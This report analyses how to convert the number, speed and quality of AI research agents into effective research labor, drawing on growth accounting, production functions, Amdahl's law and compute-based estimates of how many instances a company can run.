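# Converting AI Researcher Speed, Copies and Capability into Effective Research Labor

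## What it means to count AI researchers

AI companies use AI systems to do a growing share of the work of building their next AI systems. Anthropic describes this trend in its own laboratory in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and writes that, given enough computing power, it points towards a system that designs its successor without people. Forecasters who estimate how fast AI would then improve usually borrow from the economics of innovation and treat research as a kind of production that turns labor and equipment into better technology. A headcount roughly measures the labor of human researchers, but it is a poor guide for AI systems because they can run in very large numbers, think faster than any person, and be better or worse at research than the people they replace. Forecasters instead need a measure of effective research labor, which is the work of a whole population of researchers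 in units of one reference human researcher's work.

If a laboratory replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, does it have 900 times the research labor, and does its research go 900 times faster? Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes this case, which this report calls the full automation benchmark. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The benchmark's numbers are a convention, since a company could also automate its research by replacing each person with one slightly better AI system, which would hardly raise labor, or with a million far better ones. An earlier Forethought paper, *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), reports interviews from March 2024 in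 which five current and former researchers at leading AI companies were asked about the same figures.

If labor means hours of thinking, the answer to the first half of the question is 30 × 30 = 900, the figure Forethought uses. For the second half, Forethought's simple calculation gives a software speedup of about 15, and the five interviewees guessed 2 to 20 for AI progress as a whole. The gap between 900 and 15 comes from how the calculation converts researchers into progress, not from doubts about the AI systems' ability, which the benchmark fixes by assumption.

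### Instances, speed and quality

The count uses three properties of the AI population. An instance, or copy, is one running AI system doing research work, and N is the number running at the same time. Serial speed, s, is how many times faster than a human one instance completes a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before. Quality, q, is how good one researcher's work is compared with a reference human's, at equal speed and hours. In the benchmark, N is 30 for each person who leaves, s is 30, and q is 1.

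Multiplying speed, copies and capability together can give a misleading measure of research labor. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that if research labor could be added up into a single total, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, which seems right because the students may all be unable to do the one thing the project needs.

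The same problem affects the choice of unit. Forethought measures software by how many copies a laboratory can run on the same computing power, so software has doubled when that number doubles. It converts any gain in speed or capability into the number of extra copies that would have been equally useful. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calls parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Copies have the advantage of being countable, but they can't measure a gain in capability that no number of copies could have supplied.

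Two forecasts can also both assume 30 copies and a 30-fold speedup but describe different workforces. In earlier work, the AI Futures Project defined a "superhuman coder" as an AI as productive as a project in which every coder is as competent as the best one, works 30 times faster and exists in 30 copies. This definition raises quality as well as number and speed, but only for coding, while the benchmark covers all of AI research and leaves quality unchanged. Forethought nevertheless guesses that the two are probably close in practice.

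### Labor, research output and progress

Labor, research output and progress are easy to confuse. Labor is the work researchers do, such as reading, thinking, writing code and interpreting results. Research output is what that labor produces with the available equipment, for instance a training method that someone has tried and found to help. Progress is the rate at which AI then improves. A laboratory can double its labor and get less than double the output, because its new researchers have to wait for the same machines. Progress can also slow while output stays steady, because the easy improvements have already been made.

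Software progress is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and methods at fixed computing power, while total AI progress also includes the effect of using more computing power. Forethought assumes that software and added computing power have each recently supplied half of total progress, so it treats a fivefold speedup in total progress as a tenfold speedup in software progress. A claim that AI makes progress "ten times faster" is therefore ambiguous by a factor of about two unless it specifies software or total progress.

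### A simple production function

Economists call a formula that turns inputs into output a production function. A simple one for AI research, close to the one behind Forethought's calculation, is

rate of software progress ∝ T × (s × N^λ)^α × C^(1−α)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the formula gives only relative speeds. Whether the laboratory began with 50 researchers or 500 does not affect the comparison.

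| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Instances running at once | Replacing each of 100 people with 30 instances multiplies N by 30 |
| λ | Parallelization exponent | At λ = 0.5, four times as many copies do twice the work |
| s | Serial speed | At s = 2, ten days of step-by-step reasoning take five |
| α | Labor exponent | At α = 0.5, four times the serial labor doubles the rate of progress |
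| C | Experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas | At α = 0.5, four times the experiment compute doubles the rate |
| T | Research taste | T = 1.2 makes progress 20 percent faster with the same labor and compute |

Suppose a laboratory quadruples its copies and doubles their speed, with both exponents at 0.5. It now does eight times as much thinking. Quadrupling the copies only doubles the bracket, since 4^0.5 = 2, and doubling the speed raises it to 4. Raising the bracket to the power α gives 2, so the laboratory makes twice as much progress.

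The exponent λ does not apply to speed, because a fast researcher sees how one step turned out before choosing the next. Researchers who work side by side start without each other's results and may all try the same thing. Greenblatt and Lifland also separate speed from numbers in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, where they ask how a company would fare with fewer researchers and less serial time but the same total compute. The main simulation in Forethought's paper instead applies λ to the whole research input, labor and compute together. Only the paper's simpler calculation confines λ to parallel labor. With Forethought's values, λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, doubling the number of copies raises the rate of progress by 23 percent either way. Doubling their speed raises it by 41 percent in the simpler calculation but only 23 percent in the main simulation. This difference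 does not affect the main simulation's starting point, because Forethought enters the initial speedup from full automation as a separate estimate.

The exponent α is an elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. At α = 0.5, one percent more serial labor makes software progress about half a percent faster. Forethought's 0.5 is an assumption about labor's share in software progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar formula for science at large and sets the exponent at 0.7, because labor accounts for around 70 percent of American spending on research and development. Under such a formula, a firm that spends its money well spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. AI research relies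 more heavily on machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, though this covers particular models and not research in general. The choice of exponent hardly matters for small changes in labor, but a hundredfold increase in serial labor gives 25 times the progress at an exponent of 0.7, 10 times at 0.5 and 4.6 times at one third.

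C stands for experiment compute alone. Cunningham and colleagues separate it from inference compute, which runs finished AI models, including AI researchers, and from the compute used to train those models. T, for taste, is outside the bracket because choosing better experiments gets more out of both labor and compute, though some formulations count taste as part of labor.

Ideas also get harder to find as software improves, so the same research output yields slower improvement. With Forethought's median values, each doubling of software cuts the rate of improvement by about 16 percent if labor and compute stay constant. Tadepalli gives examples of gains that researchers can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

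Some models make it harder to replace compute with labor, or labor with compute, than this formula does. Here a laboratory that loses half its experiment compute can always make up for it with enough extra labor (twice the serial labor, at α = 0.5). Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case. Its elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, is 1. Higher values mean easier replacement, and zero means none. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the spending of four AI companies. They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and roughly zero when they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford. They had 27 observations and a good deal of guesswork in the data, and they do not claim to know which estimate is right. The formula uses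 the Cobb-Douglas case for convenience, and it may be badly off at very large amounts of labor.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a simpler way to think about work that only partly speeds up. Gene Amdahl presented it in 1967, as an argument about the gains from adding processors to a computer. If a share f of a job's time goes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes

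1 / (1 − f + f/k)

times faster. Say a research project takes 100 days, 80 of them for thinking and coding and 20 for experiments to run. AI systems that think and code 30 times faster get through the 80 days' work in 2.7 days. The project now takes 22.7 days, which makes it 4.4 times faster. Infinitely fast AI systems would still wait 20 days for the experiments, so the speedup can never pass 5.

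Amdahl's law assumes the work stays the same, but a laboratory with abundant AI labor would probably work differently. Forethought's interviewees mentioned catching subtle bugs before a run, stopping unpromising experiments early and testing more ideas at small scale. Each uses more thinking to save machine time, and the production function, unlike Amdahl's law, allows for that substitution.

The choice between Amdahl's law and the production function matters more for larger speedups. If f and α are both 0.5, and copies and experiment compute are unchanged, making thinking 10 percent faster gives a gain of 4.8 percent under Amdahl's law and 4.9 percent under the production function. Making thinking 100 times faster gives a gain of just under 2 times under Amdahl's law and 10 times under the production function. The forecasts concern enormous speedups, but evidence from modest ones fits both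 formulas about equally well.

Tadepalli's model falls between the two. It divides research into tasks, some of which only humans can do, and lets extra work on one task partly make up for too little work on another. If AI systems can do half the tasks, then with the degree of substitution used in Tadepalli's calibration, unlimited AI labor could multiply research output by at most 5.9. If no task could make up for any other, the limit would be 2, as in Amdahl's law when only half of a job can be sped up.

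### Three conversions

A forecast that starts from a stock of computer chips has to convert compute into instances, instances into labor, and labor into progress.

To estimate how many AI researchers a company can run, Whitfill and Wu multiply its inference compute by the efficiency of its software and divide by the compute one researcher needs. With 10,000 units of compute and 10 units needed per researcher, a company can run 1,000 instances. Software that halves the compute needed per researcher raises that to 2,000. The benchmark skips this conversion because it states the number of copies. The interview version also supplied the compute to run them, on top of the company's normal supply. An actual company would have to find that compute itself, and chips that run researchers cannot run experiments at the same time, so more copies (a larger N) may leave less compute for experiments (a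 smaller C).

The second conversion turns number, speed and quality into an amount of labor. It is the first to reduce the figure of 900. With Forethought's λ of 0.6, thirty copies at thirty times human speed come to about 230 times the serial labor. Quality doesn't affect that result only because the benchmark holds it equal.

The next step converts labor into progress, and the exponent α reduces the 230 to about 15. This conversion depends more than the others on the form of the equation. Cunningham and colleagues think it is not obvious what function combines human researchers, AI capabilities and experiment compute, because that depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI systems differ from people, both of which are poorly understood. They would rather measure directly how much research responds to a small rise in AI capabilities. That would show how strong the effect is at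 today's level of AI, but a forecaster would still have to assume a shape for the curve to predict what happens at 30 copies and 30 times the speed.

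## How economists adjust labor counts for quality

Economists had to add up different kinds of workers long before AI, when they did growth accounting. This method divides a country's economic growth into a part due to more labor and equipment and a remainder, the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined). An economist who counts only hours attributes any improvement in the workforce to that remainder. Gollop and Jorgenson (1983), in *Sectoral Measures of Labor Cost for the United States, 1948–1978*, point out that a total of hours counts an hour from a hospital orderly the same as an hour from a brain surgeon, although an extra hour from the surgeon is worth far more.

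### Wages as weights

The standard method is to sort workers into groups of similar people, measure how fast each group's hours grow, and average the growth rates, weighting each group by its share of total wages. Economists use wages because an employer who can hire freely will keep adding hours of each kind of work until the last hour brings in just what it costs. The wage then equals the marginal product, the value of what one more hour produces. If surgeons cost a hospital eight times as much per hour as orderlies, the last hour of a surgeon's work must be worth eight times as much as the last hour of an orderly's. This reasoning fails if employers can't hire as many people as they want at the going wage, or if pay reflects something other than output, such as bargaining power.

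The usual formula is the Törnqvist index:

ln(L₂ / L₁) = Σ ½(vᵢ₁ + vᵢ₂) × ln(Hᵢ₂ / Hᵢ₁)

L is labor input, Hᵢ is the hours of group i, vᵢ is that group's share of the wage bill, and the numbers 1 and 2 mark two successive periods. Σ means the sum over all groups. The formula averages each group's share over the two periods because the shares change as the workforce changes.

Suppose a laboratory has 90 junior researchers who each earn 1 unit and 10 seniors who each earn 4. A year later it has 80 juniors and 20 seniors, with wages and hours unchanged.

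| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Number in year 1 | 90 | 10 |
| Number in year 2 | 80 | 20 |
| Share of wage bill in year 1 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| Share of wage bill in year 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Average share | 59.6% | 40.4% |
| Growth in hours (natural log) | −0.118 | 0.693 |
| Average share × growth | −0.070 | 0.280 |

The last row sums to 0.210, and e^0.210 is 1.23, so quality-adjusted labor has risen by about 23 percent while headcount has stayed at 100. Statisticians call this difference the change in labor composition. With a junior as the reference researcher, average quality q has risen from 1.3 to 1.6.

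Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, showed how much such corrections could matter. They first estimated that total factor productivity in the American private economy grew by 1.60 percent a year from 1945 to 1965. Correcting a series of measurement errors reduced the estimate to 0.10 percent. The last correction, which replaced a plain count of man-hours with an index that separated men by years of schooling, lowered it from 0.58 to 0.10. In their data for 1963, the labor of a man with five or more years of college cost about four times as much as that of a man who had left elementary school by the fourth year. Denison, who had attributed much more of growth to advances in knowledge, challenged their result. Most of the fall from 1.60 to 0.10 came from changes in how they measured output and capital, so the labor correction is more secure than the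 overall result.

Later work divided workers into much finer groups. Gollop and Jorgenson sorted them by sex, age, education, occupation and whether they were self-employed, which gave 1,600 groups in each of 51 industries. *Productivity and U.S. economic growth* (Jorgenson, Fraumeni and Gollop, 1987) covers the approach at book length. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a version of it today. According to its *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook, the bureau divides each industry's workers into 192 groups (eight age groups, six levels of education, two sexes, and employees or self-employed). It then computes a Törnqvist index of the groups' hours and subtracts the growth of total hours from the growth of that index to get the growth of labor composition.

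The resulting adjustments are small. The bureau's *New Method for Estimating Labor Composition for Total Factor Productivity Measurement* estimates that labor composition in private business grew 0.5 percent a year between 1987 and 2020, or about 18 percent over the whole period. Forecasts of automated research involve labor multiplying by tens or hundreds, perhaps within a few years, and the formula is less reliable for jumps of that size. If the laboratory in the example went straight from 90 juniors and 10 seniors to 10 juniors and 90 seniors, its wage bill would rise from 130 to 370, a factor of 2.85. Applying the formula once to the whole jump gives only 1.85, while applying it to many small steps gives 2.85. Statisticians therefore chain the index, multiplying together the changes between neighboring periods, but yearly links may be too long for a workforce that can grow tenfold in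 a year.

### Effective researchers

Economists who study research often start from spending rather than hours. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017 working paper; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) divides research spending by a skilled wage, the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, to get an "effective number of researchers". For example, a company that employs 60 researchers at $100,000 and 10 at $400,000 spends $10 million. If the skilled wage is $100,000, those 70 people count as 100 effective researchers. An OECD discussion of the paper notes that readers often miss the difference between this measure and an ordinary supply of researchers.

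Bloom and colleagues prefer to measure research effort as spending divided by the average graduate wage, because spending adjusts for talent automatically. If a field expands by hiring less able people at lower pay, spending rises by less than headcount does. On this measure, American research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. The effort behind the steady doubling of transistors on a computer chip grew 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, or between 8-fold and 26-fold under other rules for which industry spending to count. They acknowledge that dividing by the average wage could exaggerate this growth. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so the average wage would rise more slowly than the wage of a graduate of fixed ability. They repeated the calculations with national income per person in place of the wage and got similar results. Their main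 estimates do not adjust for duplicated work.

This measure has a more serious drawback for an AI laboratory, because research spending includes equipment. At a wage of $200,000, a company that spends $1 billion on chips for experiments is counted as adding 5,000 effective researchers, even if it hires no one. Combining labor and equipment makes sense for Bloom and colleagues, who want to know how much total effort a given rate of progress takes, but forecasters of automated research need labor and experiment compute as separate inputs. Even with equipment excluded, the measure would wrongly count higher pay as more labor if companies were bidding up the pay of top AI researchers.

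Whitfill and Wu do keep labor and compute apart, and they measure labor more simply. They take each company's headcount for 2014 to 2024 from PitchBook, a business database. PitchBook does not separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff, so they assume the proportions stayed constant. They also collect wages, from company accounts where they can and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites, but they use them only to measure the price of labor relative to chips. They don't weight employees by wage, and they list the lack of any quality adjustment among the paper's limitations. Once an AI can fully replace a researcher, they add the number of copies a company can run to its human headcount, so each copy counts as one more person. This is reasonable for an AI that they define as a perfect substitute, but a forecaster can't use it for an AI that is better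 or worse than human researchers.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the whole economy, accounts for capability by dividing human work into tasks. It relates the computing power used to train and run AI to the share of tasks that AI can do and to the effective labor available for each automated task, which Epoch AI describes as a number of "digital worker" equivalents. An AI that can do only half the tasks in a job therefore adds nothing to the other half, however many copies run. The count needs no market price for AI labor because Epoch AI solves the model as if a single planner directed the economy, partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. The drawback is that the link from computing power to digital workers is an assumption that users can adjust, whereas economists can observe wages.

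### AI researchers in the accounts

An AI researcher earns no wage. In national accounts it would be closer to a machine, but a company that runs its own models on its own chips pays no rental price that could be recorded. Jorgenson and Griliches describe the same problem with ordinary equipment, which its user usually owns. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the missing rental price by adding the return the owner's money could have earned elsewhere to the machine's loss of value. For an AI researcher, this calculation would mainly give the cost of the chips.

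The cost of chips is a poor guide to an AI model's skill. Surgeons earn more than orderlies largely because few people can do surgery. But a company can copy a trained model as often as its chips allow, so an hour of the model cleaning data may cost about as much as an hour of the same model designing experiments. The price of using a model also depends on competition, which doesn't change how much research an instance does. The price can fall because a rival has released a similar model, or stay high because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, Nvidia sells a huge share of the chips.

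The price of AI labor equals its marginal product only for the last copy a company runs, and only if the company can get as many chips as it wants. The company will then start more copies until the last one does research worth no more than its chips could earn in another use, so the price equals that copy's marginal product, as a wage does for people. Say a laboratory employs 100 people at a wage of 1 and runs 100 AI copies at a price of 0.1 each. A year later it runs 500 copies at 0.02 each. It spends 10 on AI in both years, out of a total of 110, so AI has a weight of 9.1 percent and the Törnqvist index rises by only 16 percent. If each copy does the work of one person, as Whitfill and Wu assume, labor has tripled from 200 to 600.

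Which figure is closer to the truth depends on why AI is so cheap, and a price series doesn't show why. If the laboratory could use thousands more instances but can't get the chips, each one may be doing a person's work at a tenth of the wage or less, and the index greatly understates the gain. If the laboratory has more instances than good work for them, the last few hundred may add very little, and the one-for-one count overstates the gain.

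Replacing old models with cheaper, more capable ones causes a further problem. If the statistician puts all AI instances in one group, an hour of this year's model counts the same as an hour of last year's. Fraumeni (2021), in *An improved production model to estimate productivity*, similarly objects that economists adjust equipment for its changing efficiency as it ages but do not adjust hours as workers age. Giving each model its own group would help, but a new model had no hours in the previous period, and the formula can't compute growth from zero. The statistician would have to leave out the model's arrival and start with its second period, which would miss most of the gain if companies switch to a new model within weeks.

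An index of hours has no separate term for speed or duplicated work. Jorgenson and Griliches illustrate the choice of units with tractors, which a statistician can count in tractor hours or horsepower hours. The better unit is the one in which the marginal products of different tractors always move in proportion. The equivalent for AI would be speed-adjusted hours, which count one instance at ten times human speed the same as ten instances at human speed. With Forethought's parallelization exponent of 0.6, however, ten copies do about four times the work of one, while the fast instance does ten times as much. This ratio changes with the number of copies, so no fixed conversion into hours can be right. The Törnqvist index also doubles whenever every group's hours double, whatever the weights, so a forecaster has to allow for duplicated work separately.

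### Other possible weights

Task prices are one substitute for wages. A laboratory could value an AI's bug fix at what a contractor would charge for it, without using the price of chips. But the contractor's price reflects how many bug fixes people buy now. If a literature review costs $1,000 and AI systems write 10,000 of them in a week, the laboratory would value the week's work at $10 million, even if it had a use for only twenty reviews. Using the lower price that would follow such an increase in supply could instead undervalue the work, because even the twenty useful reviews would count for almost nothing. Some of the most important research work, such as judging which direction to pursue, also has no price because nobody sells it separately.

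Measured output, such as the number of improvements to training that hold up in tests, is closer to what forecasters care about. But it overrates AI systems with plenty of experiment compute, since they can test more ideas than equally good systems with less. It would also underrate later systems, which face harder problems because earlier systems have solved the easy ones. And a forecaster who measures AI labor by the progress it produced can't then use that labor to explain the progress, because the reasoning would be circular. Jorgenson and Griliches similarly warn that if economists infer the quality of an input from the productivity growth that follows, they eliminate productivity change by definition.

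A laboratory's willingness to pay for its AI systems comes closest to measuring their marginal product. Its managers could answer in human units by saying how many human researchers they would accept in exchange for losing some of the systems. But they would be guessing about a trade that nobody has offered them, and their answer would depend on how much experiment compute they had. If they answered in money, they would probably include the value of staying ahead of competitors, which is not labor. The answer would also depend on how many systems they stood to lose. A laboratory might pay almost nothing to avoid losing one of its thousand copies and a very large sum to avoid losing them all, so dividing that sum by a thousand would greatly overstate what the last copy adds.

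## How many AI researchers a given amount of compute can run

Unlike the full automation benchmark, a real company has to calculate how many AI researchers its chips can run. It needs to know how many chips it has, what share of them it gives to AI researchers, how many tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) those chips produce per second, and how many tokens per second each instance gets. To compare the result with a human staff, it also needs to know how many tokens it takes to do the work a human researcher does in an hour.

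instances = chips × share for researchers × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per instance

human equivalents = instances × tokens per hour per instance ÷ tokens per hour of human research

Suppose a company has a million chips and gives a tenth of them to AI researchers. If each chip produces 200 tokens a second, those 100,000 chips produce 20 million tokens a second, enough to run 400,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each. If an hour of human research takes 40,000 tokens, each instance does 4.5 hours of human research every hour, and the company has the equivalent of 1.8 million people working at once. If an hour of human research takes 4 million tokens, the same 400,000 instances are equivalent to 18,000 people.

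Forecasters know some of these quantities much better than others. They can estimate chip stocks from sales and spending. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit) by the end of 2025. Chip counts in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) imply about 21 million, if each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips equals 2.5 H100s, as Dean assumes. For the share of a company's compute that runs AI researchers, Dean uses 6 percent, but calls the whole breakdown of compute use a best guess rather than an informed forecast. Benchmarks measure token rates for existing models, but not for a future model that can do research unaided. The number of tokens in an hour of human research is the least certain quantity, with estimates that differ by factors of thousands.

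### Greenblatt's example

Greenblatt and Lifland compare hypothetical companies, one of which has 10 million H100s. It uses 2 million of them to run AI researchers as good as the best humans. Each researcher takes about 10 chips and works at 50 times human speed, so the company can run 200,000. The same chips could run 10 million researchers at human speed, each on a fifth of a chip. These numbers are basically AI 2027's estimates for the point when AI researchers become superhuman. Greenblatt did not derive them from the properties of a particular model, but reports getting similar numbers independently.

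The speed multiplier of 50 includes a factor of 3 because AI systems work around the clock and people work about eight hours a day. Without that factor, the multiplier is about 17, which also includes some benefit from easier coordination and from handing simple tasks to weaker models. The 200,000 instances therefore do the work of about 3.3 million people at any moment, and over a full day they do the work of 10 million people working eight hours each. Multiplying the 10 million by three to allow for nights would count the extra hours twice.

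A factor of three for continuous work is cautious if the instances always have something useful to do, since a person who works 40 hours a week works less than a quarter of the time. But continuous work shortens a project only if the project takes longer than a working day. A person and an AI that thinks at human speed both finish eight hours of work in eight hours, but 24 hours of work takes the person three working days and the AI one day.

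### How many tokens a chip produces

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers set in training) from memory, along with the stored context of the task so far. One reading of the weights can serve many instances at once, but each instance has its own context. Epoch AI estimated the speed of Kimi K2.6, an open model, on racks of 72 Blackwell chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and an 8,000-token context takes up about 0.3 gigabytes, so hundreds of instances can share each reading of the weights while adding little to the data read. In theory, a rack could produce over 600,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI then fitted the calculation to 111 test runs of a closely related model, which lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second, or about 5,600 per chip.

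Long contexts greatly reduce the number of AI researchers that a given amount of compute can run. Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips in the world could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 when each request contains 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion at 25,000 tokens and 500 million at 128,000. Sixteen times as much input therefore cuts output by a factor of 40. AI researchers would probably need long contexts, since the average coding agent's request already has around 25,000 tokens of input and long sessions reach several hundred thousand. But the estimates treat each request as a single exchange, and output would fall less for an agent that keeps its context in memory between steps.

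A company can make each instance faster by putting fewer of them on each chip, but it then gets fewer tokens in total. Dean works this out for a future model with 10 trillion parameters (weights), running on 1,000 custom chips with the processing power of 100,000 H100s. If the company fills the chips' memory with copies, it can run 440,000 at 45 tokens a second each, or about 20 million tokens a second in total. If it runs only 1,000 copies, each is 30 times faster, at 1,350 tokens a second, but total output falls to 1.35 million. Greenblatt converts 200,000 fast researchers into 10 million slow ones but says this ignores the gain in total output from running them more slowly, so the number of slow researchers would probably be higher.

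Dean's estimate of 440,000 copies also assumes that contexts are stored in compressed form. With the model dimensions that Dean lists, an uncompressed 20,000-token context would take at least ten times as much memory, and a tenth as many copies would fit. The assumption is reasonable, because Kimi K2.6 already compresses its contexts heavily, but the count still depends a great deal on details of a model that nobody has built.

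### How many tokens equal an hour of research

Dean assumes that humans think at about 10 words a second, or roughly 41,000 tokens an hour, which is several times faster than people talk. That may be a fair guess at the speed of thought, but it doesn't show that an AI can do an hour's worth of human research in 41,000 tokens.

Greenblatt and Lifland compare hardware instead. They estimate that a second of human thought takes 10^14 to 10^15 arithmetic operations, which an H100 can perform in 0.1 to 1 second. Their AI researcher takes 0.2 seconds of an H100's time, or 0.6 seconds without the round-the-clock factor. Both figures fall within the human range, but the AI may need far more or far less arithmetic than a person to reach the same result.

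Current use of AI shows that a plain token count can overstate how much labor AI provides. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees each used about 1 million output tokens a day in one month. If an hour of human thinking equals 41,000 tokens, each employee used the equivalent of about 24 hours of human thinking a day, or three people's working days. By that count, Meta would have gained the equivalent of about 250,000 extra staff, which it plainly has not.

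Measuring the tokens an AI uses to complete a piece of research would give a better conversion rate between tokens and hours of human research. If an AI uses 2 million tokens on research that takes a person eight hours, one hour of human research equals 250,000 tokens. The rate would vary from task to task.

Anthropic compared nine Claude agents with two human researchers on an open-ended AI safety problem, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, used about $18,000 in compute, and closed 97 percent of a performance gap. The researchers closed 23 percent in a week. Each agent cost about $22.50 an hour, which probably includes its experiments as well as its thinking. The comparison does not give a rate for converting agent-hours into human hours, because the researchers worked perhaps 80 hours between them and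 nobody knows how much of the gap they would have closed in 800.

### Why published estimates differ

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, estimates how many copies a company could run from the compute it uses for training. Suppose the company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the finished model, so in another 100 days the same chips could process 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.2 million a second. That is enough for 400,000 copies, each producing 13 tokens, or roughly ten words, a second. This is an upper estimate, because chips generating text often wait for data from memory and do less arithmetic than they could.

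Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute needed to train a leading model in 2025 could run "probably hundreds of thousands" of copies at about ten words a second. They expect that number to reach many millions within a few years if companies use efficiency gains to run more copies rather than faster ones. For comparison, they guess that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do research and development on AI software, most of them not working on the most advanced systems.

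Greenblatt, Lifland and Dean describe later companies with more chips and much faster instances. To put their estimates on the same basis, the table divides Greenblatt's speed by three to remove the factor for working around the clock, and converts Dean's token rates at 41,000 tokens per human hour.

| | Greenblatt and Lifland | Dean, first quarter of 2027 | Dean, third quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
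| Company's compute, in H100s | 10 million | 7 million | 12 million |
| Share for AI researchers | 20% | 6% | 6% |
| Instances | 200,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Speed while working | 17 times human | 20 times human | 31 times human |
| Equivalent number of people thinking at once | 3.3 million | 6 million | 16 million |
| Equivalent number of people on eight-hour days | 10 million | 18 million | 47 million |
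| People thinking at once per H100 assigned | 1.7 | 15 | 20 |

Dean expects superhuman coders in the first quarter and superhuman AI researchers in the third, so the last column is the closer match for Greenblatt's example. Dean gives researchers a smaller share of compute than Greenblatt does, because running more of them would leave too little for experiments, but gets about twelve times as much human-speed thinking from each chip. Part of the difference comes from Dean's custom chips, which have twice the memory bandwidth of H100s with the same processing power. Dean also counts each AI token as equal to a human one, making no allowance for AIs that need to reason at greater length than people. Greenblatt assumes the company can run about as many human-speed researchers as it has chips.

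Dean's figures also differ from each other. The detailed forecast for the last quarter of 2027 has 600,000 copies, each running at 430 tokens a second. The summary has about a million copies by the end of that year, each running at 500 words a second. Even if every word were a single token, the summary's total would be about twice as many tokens a second.

### Long reasoning, falling costs and idle time

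The first AI systems that can do all of AI research may need to reason at great length. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which an AI thinks for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one. Ten million instances would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Greenblatt also thinks it plausible that a company would at first have fewer and slower AI researchers for this reason. He describes the example as a company some time after full automation, once costs have fallen.

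A given amount of compute can run more AI researchers as software improves. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of running AI models doubles about every six months. This is the midpoint between an eight-month doubling time for training efficiency, which leaves out some improvements made after training, and a doubling time of about four months based on the price of running models, which also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. At that rate, compute that runs 1,000 copies today will run 4,000 equally capable copies in a year. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is also growing 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips. Together, these trends would increase the number of copies about 14-fold a year.

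Closing a thousandfold gap between AI and human thinking would take about five years on fixed hardware, or a little under three if the stock of chips also kept growing. Eth and Davidson suggest that full automation could shorten the doubling time to a month or two, which would close the gap in 10 to 20 months. But their guess assumes a large increase in research labor, which AI systems would not yet supply if they needed thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought. A company may also use the saved compute for larger models or longer reasoning, which would give it better researchers but not necessarily more of them.

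Agents don't produce tokens all the time. An agent may wait for a tool, such as a program that runs its code, or wait days for an experiment to finish. Meanwhile, the chips can serve other agents. If each agent writes only a quarter of the time, the same chips can support four times as many agents as they could if each wrote constantly, provided there is somewhere to store their contexts. But the larger group produces no more tokens in total. Waiting also reduces the benefit of working around the clock, because an agent with nothing to do until a training run ends gains nothing from the extra hours.

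### Agents at work today

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, by Anthropic's own count, around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. If each agent did as much in an hour as a person, 30,000 agents working around the clock would do as much as 90,000 people working eight-hour days. By comparison, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a future leading AI company with about 4,000 human employees.

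These agents could run on a small share of a large company's compute. Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.7 produces about 40 to 45 tokens a second for each user. At that rate, 30,000 agents writing continuously would produce about 1.3 million tokens a second. Three racks of Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 could produce that many with short contexts, but contexts of 128,000 tokens would require about 130 racks, or 9,000 chips. Claude may well need several times more chips, but Dean forecasts that the leading AI company will have the equivalent of 4 million H100s in 2026.

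Many of the agents may also be idle at any moment. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If those were roughly all the decisions these 30,000 agents made that month, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. It could have spent that time reasoning or waiting for a program to finish, and the published figures don't separate the two. They also don't show how many agents were working on parts of the same task or repeating one another's work.

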